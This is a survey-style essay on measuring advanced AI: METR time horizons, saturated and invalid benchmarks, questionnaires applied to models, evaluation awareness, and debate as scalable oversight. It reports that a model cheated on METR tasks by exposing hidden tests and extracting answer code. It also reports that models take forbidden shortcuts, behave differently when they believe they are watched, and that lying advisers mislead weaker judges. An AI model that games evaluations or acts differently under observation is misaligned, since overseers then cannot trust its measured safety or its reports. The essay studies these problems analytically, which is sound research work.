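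The next month METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts.

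| How METR counts attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several long tasks, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as failures may also be wrong, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Reviewers might also miss the cleverest cheating and record it as success, and this error would become more likely as models improve. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

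The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in them might cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found an error in the other direction. METR's averages ignore people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised horizons by 28–47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubled every human time would double every horizon without changing the doubling time.

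However, equal steps along the scale aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

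METR updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

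Longer tasks raise the ceiling but can't remove it, because the scale needs a human time for every task. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, so nobody can say how many hours a human would need to prove it. The horizons also apply mainly to software tasks that a program can score. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

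### A mathematics test that ran out

Epoch AI, a research organisation, hired mathematicians to write a set of difficult problems called FrontierMath. When it released the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its release. The tier can still distinguish Astra from weaker systems, but not from a stronger one.

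In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch reported that it had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. So when a very strong system disagrees with the answer key, the examiner can't assume that the system is wrong. Mathematicians can check the argument, but examiners in fields without proofs may have no way to tell which is right.

A system can also get full marks because it has seen the questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the problems. Outsiders had to take the company's word that it kept this promise, though none of this shows that it didn't.

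### What a score stands for

The factoring test has no ceiling, since there are always larger primes, but it measures only factoring. A program could score very high on it and be unable to do anything else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it claims to measure, and a test called "mathematical reasoning" needs it as well as a wide range of scores.

In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. According to Branford and Kraft's summary, more than half gave a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless. The review doesn't quite support that, because a test can be valid even if its designers never checked. But designers who offer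 no evidence of validity give users little reason to trust their tests.

Tests of agents can go wrong at more stages. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, lists three: writing the tasks, simulating the people the agent deals with, and marking the results. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid information, 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The percentages are illustrative, and Caban presents the multiplication as a rule of thumb.

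The faults Caban documents are more persuasive than the formula. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. Of the 55 papers he surveyed, 26 gave no measure of agreement between markers that corrected for chance. This matters because two markers who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. He selected the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

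Psychologists use factor analysis to find out whether different tests measure the same thing. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, the method attributes part of each score to a shared ability. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied it to 591 language models and 12 tests, and found a strong general factor like the one in human intelligence tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such a factor may largely reflect the models' size. Larger networks tend to do better on nearly every test, so their scores rise together, just as children's shoe sizes and reading scores rise together because both increase with age. Kearns built a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than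 ordinary factor analysis did, and it removed the factor that seemed to stand for size. It also predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method that condenses each language model's benchmark scores into a few numbers without allowing for measurement error.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single ladder of intelligence raises the question of how strongly AI abilities correlate, and Kearns's evidence partly answers it. The abilities correlate strongly, but much of the correlation may come from comparing large models with small ones, so two models of the same size could still have quite different strengths. The evidence consists entirely of benchmark scores, though, so it can't show that any of the abilities extends beyond tests. The method is also hard to apply to companies' strongest models, because their sizes are rarely published.

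### Scales made for people

An IQ score ranks a person among other people. The average is 100, and 15 points represent one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Only about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, so no tester could find enough people to establish what that score means. Some items also stop measuring intelligence well below that level. Many IQ tests ask people to repeat digits backwards because those who do it well tend to reason well, but a one-line program that cannot reason can reverse a million digits.

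Personality questionnaires don't have this ceiling, but the experimental evidence on whether they work on language models is mixed. In 2023 Greg Serapio-García and colleagues gave two standard questionnaires to Google's PaLM models, which answered in the roles of many different people. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave consistent answers to items about the same trait. When the researchers told a model to act out particular traits, its questionnaire scores also matched the traits that separate software detected in social media posts it wrote.

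The same year, Tom Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed that they were introverted and also that they were extraverted. The models' answers also didn't separate into the five traits that psychologists find in people. In 2025 Pengrui Han and colleagues reported that training had made models' self-descriptions more stable and more human-like, but that these descriptions didn't reliably predict how the models behaved in tasks, such as those involving risk-taking. Giving a model a persona changed its self-description but had little consistent effect on its behaviour.

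These findings fit together if the questionnaires measure how consistently a model plays a character. A model can describe a cautious person, and write posts like one, without being cautious when it controls a budget. On this evidence the scores help to predict what a model will write in the same role, but observers shouldn't use them to predict its actions. (Models may also answer differently if they recognise the questionnaire.)

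Surveys of values have a similar problem. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to Google models from 2022. Small changes in wording, such as asking whether family was "unimportant" instead of "important", led to divergent answers. Johnson got more reliable results by asking each question in several ways, averaging the answers and correcting for the model's bias towards particular options. But even a steady average can mislead, because if half the answers strongly endorse religion and the other half dismiss it, the average suggests a mild attitude that none of them expressed.

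Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had more success in 2025 by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models made choices that fitted a single ranking more consistently. Because this method doesn't need human norms, it suits intelligences unlike our own better than a questionnaire does. But the choices were hypothetical, so the researchers would still need to test whether the ranking predicts what a model does when its choice has consequences.

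### Ways to raise the ceiling

Testers can hire better experts to write harder questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that this gets steadily more expensive as AI systems improve, because few people can write questions at the systems' level. Its evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals, who generally earned more per hour for AI work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

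The data come from micro1, which recruits and supplies such experts for AI work and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that they are scarce and valuable. The tasks included AI training as well as evaluation, and high pay for hard tasks doesn't show that the resulting test items could distinguish between the best systems. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the cost of writing items rises ever more steeply. The pay data make this plausible but don't establish it.

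Their advice on secrecy is useful however much experts cost. Test organisers should keep current questions private, but publish who writes them, who pays and how the organisers check for leaks. FrontierMath's organisers did not at first disclose who paid for it. *How to game the METR plot* describes the risk of revealing too much about the questions. In 2025 the best models' horizons lay between one and four hours. The test had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. A company could, even unintentionally, raise its model's horizon by training it on those topics.

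Machines might write harder tests than people can, but they have had mixed results so far. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for AI systems in METR's November update, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Machines do better when a game's rules determine whether a test has worked. The program that found KataGo's blindness to rings of stones in effect wrote a test that no human player had thought of. Without such rules, a machine-written test can reflect the habits of the machine that wrote it. Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

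If there are several strong systems, testers can have them compete against each other, which gives each one opponents at the right level. Suppose system A is 800 Elo points above the best human player and system B is 200 points above A. Against the human, A would score 99.0% and B 99.7%, and each would have to play over a thousand games to establish the difference. If they played each other, B would score 76%, and about a dozen games would probably be enough. Testers can then compare B with a still stronger system, and so on, far beyond the point where human opponents are useful.

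The chain of ratings assumes that playing strength is a single quantity. That assumption failed for a program trained to attack KataGo, which beat KataGo but lost to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. No set of ratings can fit all three results. Most work, unlike a game, also has no rule that decides who won, so someone has to judge.

Measuring real-world outcomes avoids both problems, since a company can count how many of its jobs an agent finished. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures from OpenAI's own research. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that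 run the models.

These results are far below what a reader of METR's chart might expect from agents that can do a week's work. The 80% horizon is the length of task that agents complete four times out of five. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that chart-based estimates of this horizon are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmark tasks having clear instructions and a mechanical test of success. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

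The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because staff choose which jobs to give the agents. OpenAI warns that this choice may change as the agents improve. If researchers hand over harder work each month, the success rate could stay the same while the agents get much better. OpenAI could correct for this by giving each new agent the same sample of jobs from March, but that fixed test would eventually become too easy.

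## Subjects that know they are being studied

Even a test that copied a real job exactly would mislead observers if the subject behaved differently because it knew it was being tested. Social scientists call this reactivity and have argued for decades about how large the effect is.

### From Hawthorne to Orne

The best-known example comes from the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where researchers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. In the textbook version, output rose whenever they changed the lights, even when they dimmed them, because the workers responded to the attention. The economists Steven Levitt and John List analysed the surviving data in 2011 and didn't find this pattern. The researchers had changed the lights on Sundays, and output rose on Mondays whether or not the lights had changed. Levitt and List found only hints of a subtler effect of being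 studied.

In a later experiment at the factory, the output of five women assembling telephone relays rose by about 30%. The researchers were watching the women closely, but had also changed their pay scheme and replaced two of the original five.

Reactivity exists, though nobody knows how large it usually is. In 2014 Jim McCambridge and colleagues reviewed 19 studies designed to measure it, eight of them randomised trials. Most found some effect. But the studies differed so much, and were so open to bias, that the reviewers thought little could be known with confidence about how large the effect is, what causes it or when it occurs. They wanted researchers to replace the single idea of a Hawthorne effect with more specific ones.

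One of these more specific ideas was already half a century old. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne described his search for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. He gave them 2,000 sheets of additions and told them to keep working until he returned. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before they did. In another version, people tore each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and still kept going for hours, because they assumed the experiment had some purpose, such as testing their endurance. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which people guess a study's purpose. Someone who thinks a study is about patience will tend to be patient, whether or not anyone is watching.

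As a check, Orne also suggested that researchers describe the procedure to people who won't go through it and ask what they would do. If their answers match what the real participants did, the participants may only have been doing what they thought was expected of them.

### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to hide the study from its subjects. For a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies than those with black-sounding names. An employer could have exposed the study by calling an applicant's old school, but few would bother. Hiding a study therefore depends on subjects noticing or checking less than the researcher planned for, and it becomes less reliable as subjects become more perceptive.

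Habituation, which helped Harry Collins among the physicists, can work on perceptive subjects too, but only if they remember the observer.

Unobtrusive measures use traces that people leave without thinking about research. In a 1966 book on the subject, Eugene Webb and colleagues described a Chicago museum that had to replace the floor tiles around its hatching-chick exhibit every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. An observer could infer from the wear that the exhibit was popular. This works on visitors of any intelligence as long as they don't care what observers learn from the floor. A subject that did care, and could work out which traces an observer might use, would be harder to study this way.

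Records of ordinary work, such as payrolls and computer logs, depend least on subjects not knowing they are observed. Employees may know that their employer keeps logs, but if it always does, the logs show how employees behave under the usual amount of observation, which is normally what the researcher wants to know.

### Telling a test from real use

In AI, the problem starts with evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 language models, using 746 transcripts of chats and agents' work sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the request seemed to come from a genuine need. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

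The researchers then calculated how often a judge gave a test a higher score than a real interaction. Suppose two tests score 0.8 and 0.6, and two real interactions score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a test and a real interaction, the test scores higher in three and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the judge gets 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge would get 1.

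The 12 judges scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, with scores rising from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI, from 0.76 to 0.87 at Google and from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic. Anthropic's rise may partly reflect model size, since its lowest-scoring model, Haiku 4.5, is small and its highest-scoring model, Opus 4.6, is large. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a similar trend among Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

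Some of what looks like recognition of tests is recognition of writing style. In a separate comparison, six models each produced real-use transcripts and judged all six sets. Every judge rated the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had written the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. A researcher who took most real-use examples from Opus 4.5 would therefore overestimate every judge's ability to spot tests. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the last few messages, but this didn't remove the effect. They recommend taking the real-use transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

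The judges also often mistook real use for testing. In the six-model comparison, they answered "test" about half the time, although every transcript came from real use. This doesn't lower the main score, which depends only on whether tests rank above real interactions. Their answers also depended on the question. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never detected a test when asked about the motive for the request, but usually did when asked where the transcript came from.

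Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. If they don't, they could be better at spotting tests than the results suggest.

### Noticing, mentioning and acting

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, for two successive Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 was less likely to say unprompted that it might be in a test, doing so in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An observer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less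 aware.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open-weight models' remarks about being tested with their internal states. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe could distinguish tests from real chats with a score above 0.7 at its best layer. However, it barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These low correlations are weaker evidence of a disconnect than they seem, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers didn't mention a test, leaving the probe very little to predict.

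Models that seem to recognise tests may be recognising only the format of an exam. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open-weight models and found that 24 beat chance at spotting tests. The best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. The researchers then changed the prompts so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked casual, and the best model scored 0.622. One of Google's Gemma models fell from 0.676 on the original transcripts to 0.508, apparently because it had been spotting exam questions rather than tests.

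Nayan and colleagues also compared measures of how well models recognise tests, how they behave, and how easily researchers can alter either. Only one of 15 correlations between these measures was significant, so observers can't assume that the models best at spotting tests change their behaviour most.

### Safer, less safe or much the same

Several studies have found that models behave better when they recognise a test. Bharadwaj summarises one by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. It compared two versions of OLMo, an open-weight model, that differed only in some extra training. The later version more often mentioned being tested, and the study found that this inflated its measured safety. The extra training could also have made the model more cautious directly, so comparing the versions isn't enough to establish the cause.

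An experiment that changes only what the model is told avoids this problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. In half the runs, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. With Fable 5.1, an earlier version, the rate went from 57% to 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and the line may have worked partly by hinting that behaviour matters, not only by revealing the test. Even so, two closely related models reacted very differently to the same line.

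*AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) reports an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas under a rule that they set aside a value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 percentage points in one model to 50 in another, and it also depended on the value. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

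OpenAI found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which company researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real coding work. The test measured whether models respected warnings they came across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

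The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the result. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material a model reads). A model that suspects planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning. The models that guessed wrong seem to have been trying to pass the test they thought they were taking, much like the human subjects Orne described.

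But the guesses weren't assigned at random. Some warnings may have looked more like planted instructions, and a model might have ignored those warnings in real work too. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match the tests to real cases only approximately.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The paper divides the model's remarks about being tested into those that mention its ability to follow instructions and those that mention its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark. Averaging over both kinds could make recognizing a test appear to have little effect when it has two large effects in opposite directions.

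Results also depend on the choice of measure. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. When they detected refusals by searching for key words, only one of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect. When a language model judged the same answers, 21 did. Telling the models that a grader would assess them lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%. The models may have reacted to the seriousness of the introduction rather than to being tested.

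Models can also react in ways unrelated to safety. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 hold 100 debates about whether AI is conscious. The copies' vocabulary became about 25% more varied over a debate when they were told that university researchers were evaluating them, but about 18% more varied when the researchers were only an audience. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call the human Hawthorne effect well established, but McCambridge's review, which they cite, was much more doubtful. Their result concerns only writing style, so it can't show whether the copies would act differently.

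These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Some models react strongly to being tested and some hardly at all, and the direction of the reaction depends on the purpose they infer for the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness of being tested has already influenced tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The evidence supports that claim well, but it would not support a general correction, such as taking ten points off every safety score.

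### Changing the signal inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to weaken its recognition of a test and see how its behaviour changes. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes how Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov quotes a similar result from an Anthropic report on a later model. Suppressing one pattern moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect.

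Altering a pattern might separately affect whether the models recognise that they are being watched and how they behave, just as alcohol can make a dinner guest both less observant and less polite without one causing the other. So if the models behave worse after the change, it does not necessarily follow that they had been behaving well because they thought someone was watching.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the 5,000 units in an open-weight model, QwQ-32B, whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was being tested. They then held each unit at its usual level for other text. In their main experiments, which also covered versions of OLMo, similar changes cut the rate at which models wrote that they were being tested from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. Holding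 random units steady had little effect.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test. The loss of remarks about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. When the researchers repeated the experiment but preserved the part of the units' output that directly promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back, although the remarks stayed rare. Roughly half of the original effect therefore came from disturbing refusal itself. Attributing the whole effect to test recognition would have greatly overestimated how much the model was behaving well because it recognized a test.

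Some of the remaining effect may come from recognition that the model never puts into words. Researchers can't easily tell when this happens, because asking the model changes the situation, and knowing that a prompt came from a test doesn't reveal whether the model noticed. Donnelly and colleagues built their model with the tell-tale symbol to get around this. On the same scale as the judges above, the best readings from the probes, the lens and the question-answering model had median scores of only 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63. All three were close to guessing on one of the four sets of prompts.

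### Whether realism can keep up

Researchers can make tests more realistic, but newer models may still recognize tests that earlier ones did not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulations of real use among the company's methods, but according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that each generation of models is better at noticing artificial data and inconsistencies in tool outputs. Even replaying real conversations doesn't solve this, because someone still has to simulate the tool outputs.

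Extra detail, such as a convincing website for an invented company, also may not help if the task is one that no company would request. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that whether open-weight models recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

Observers can instead mix occasional tests into ordinary work, as retailers do with mystery shoppers. Suppose one task in 1,000 is a test, and the subject suspects 70% of tests but also 10% of real tasks. In 1,000 tasks it will correctly suspect 0.7 tests on average and wrongly suspect about 100 real tasks. Fewer than 1% of its suspicions are right. The subject's superior reasoning helps the observer here, because a subject that reasons well about probabilities should treat even a suspicious task as real.

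This works only while false alarms are common. If the subject wrongly suspected just one real task in 10,000, nearly 90% of its suspicions would be right. The figures from OpenAI's study suggest that false alarms are still frequent, but they may become rarer, since scores on *EvalDetectBench* have risen.

Researchers can avoid imitating real work by observing it, but they then have to wait for the behaviour they want to study. If a failure happens once in 10,000 tasks, an observer needs to examine about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers most want to test rare emergencies in which a failure would do serious harm, and they can't wait for those to happen. Records of real work can still show how inaccurate a test is for common behaviour, as they did for OpenAI's test of warnings.

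### When the subject has read the methods literature

A student who has read about a famous experiment makes a poor participant in a repeat of it. Psychologists can ask participants what they have read and exclude those who know the experiment. A language model's training data may include the original paper, criticism of it and advice on hiding a study's purpose. Every copy of the model has the same training, so excluding some copies would not solve the problem.

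Orne's check becomes easier with such a subject, because researchers can run it on copies. They show some copies the materials for each version of an experiment and ask what the study is about and how a participant would be expected to behave. If the copies predict the difference the researchers later find, demand characteristics could explain it. If they can't, that explanation is less likely. The check has the same weakness as *EvalDetectBench*, since it relies on the copies' honesty.

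Observers can also vary the stated purpose of a test. They could give copies of the system the same task and tell some that it measures speed, others that it measures honesty, and the rest nothing. Differences between the groups would measure reactivity directly, much as the 2019 cooperation game separated the effect of a partner's identity from the effect of the player's beliefs. If the copies behaved the same way in every group, observers would have more reason to expect that behaviour when the system is at work, though a system that disbelieved all the descriptions would produce the same result.

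Observers need to know what a subject thought a test was for before they interpret either its failures or its successes. OpenAI's models, for example, ignored warnings in a test but largely respected them in real work. By contrast, it is hard to see why being tested would have tempted Fable 5.1, which took shortcuts in 53% of runs even after reading that the task measured behaviour.

A developer could train a model without the methods literature, but the result would be a different system and might not behave like the original. Leaving the literature out might also not help for long. The people who spent hours adding numbers for Orne had never read about demand characteristics, but they still looked for a purpose in the task.

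## Weaker judges who question stronger informants

An observer who can't follow what a subject did can ask it for an explanation, or ask another AI system to assess the explanation. Either way, the observer has to judge claims from more knowledgeable informants, like Goldman's novice choosing between experts. Interactive proofs solve this problem only for exact questions. For other questions, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018.

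### Two debaters and a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of someone choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first system can't answer that, Bali wins. The judge could not have thought of either point but can follow both. The first system could have raised other objections, but a good debater picks the strongest one, so if that objection fails, it suggests that the others would have failed too.

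Debate assumes that the true answer wins when both sides argue as well as possible. Irving and Askell thought this would depend on the judge. Debate could help a judge who recognises a good argument, but a judge with strong biases might reward whichever side exploited those biases. They suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it, and they didn't know whether people were above it.

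They wanted social scientists to find out. The AI systems of 2019 couldn't hold such debates, so people would debate in their place, and the researchers would study how well other people judged them. *Machine behaviour*, published the same year, instead asked scientists to study the machines. A cognitive scientist's post, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, says that the title of their article has misled many readers. The post argues that the article described a narrow job for people who could both program and run large experiments on human subjects, with perhaps two openings a year at most.

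In an informal trial, two experts in theoretical computer science, one honest and one lying, debated in front of a layperson. The layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed and so never corrected. In the next trial the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate identified the honest expert.

### Judging a story from quotations

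*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell had in mind. The 19 participants, many of them from a university debating team, served as both debaters and judges across 413 sessions. The judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters had read. Debaters could say anything, but the software marked genuine quotations from the story so the judge could trust them. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer.

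In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions with AI debaters. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for the quality of their explanations and how often they agreed with the other judges.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | about 50%, by guessing | 74% | 84% |
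| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50%, by guessing | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate made no significant difference with GPT-4, apparently because the model was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. A method that works on a model this bad at lying may therefore fail on a more skilled one.

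Khan and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4-Turbo and other models write several versions of each argument and use the one that another model found most convincing. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was. This is probably because in a debate the honest side also becomes more persuasive, and it has more evidence to draw on.

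The judges in both experiments lacked only information, and any of them could have got it by reading the story, which was about as long as a magazine article. But a judge who had seen everything a superhuman system had seen might still not understand why the system drew its conclusion. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

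### Advice from stronger chess players

Chess gives a better test of a gap in reasoning because everyone can see the whole board. LordWilmgaddark's post *Deception chess* recruits players for such a test. Three stronger players advise a weak player in a game against a computer, but two of the advisers are secretly trying to make the weak player lose. The post compares this to a researcher getting help from an AI system that may be malicious.

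*Deception Chess* describes the first game. The organiser estimated the player Alex's rating at 800 to 900, the advisers' at up to 1600 and the computer's at 1200 to 1300. At a difference of 400 points, the Elo formula gives Alex an expected score of about 9% without help, but he beat the computer with the advisers' help. He said that he could often recognise a good move he would never have found himself, and that it reassured him whenever all three advisers agreed.

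Alex didn't work out whom to trust, though. At the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had been giving good advice to gain Alex's confidence, planning to betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. At one point the liar invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of what everyone thought was the best move. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved Alex from a mistake that the honest adviser had recommended.

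The gap was wider in the second game, where a beginner took advice from players rated about 1900 on a chess website. The beginner couldn't follow lines of play more than a move or two deep, so the advisers argued from general principles, and the honest one found it harder to show that his advice was better. The beginner was short of time and captured a rook despite the honest adviser's protests, then lost his queen and later the game.

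The organiser held only these two games, and nobody played the same computer without advice for comparison. The beginner was also confused by chess notation. The games suggest why a wider gap might make good advice harder to recognise, but they can't show how much harder.

Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure this in 2025 with games between stronger and weaker language models. For a gap of 400 Elo points, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to catch a backdoor hidden in code. How much a given gap weakens oversight therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. The overseers were AI systems, so the figures may not apply to people.

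### Debates between stronger AI systems

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion beforehand, but people usually do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after hearing from a single AI adviser, and the mainstream group benefited most.

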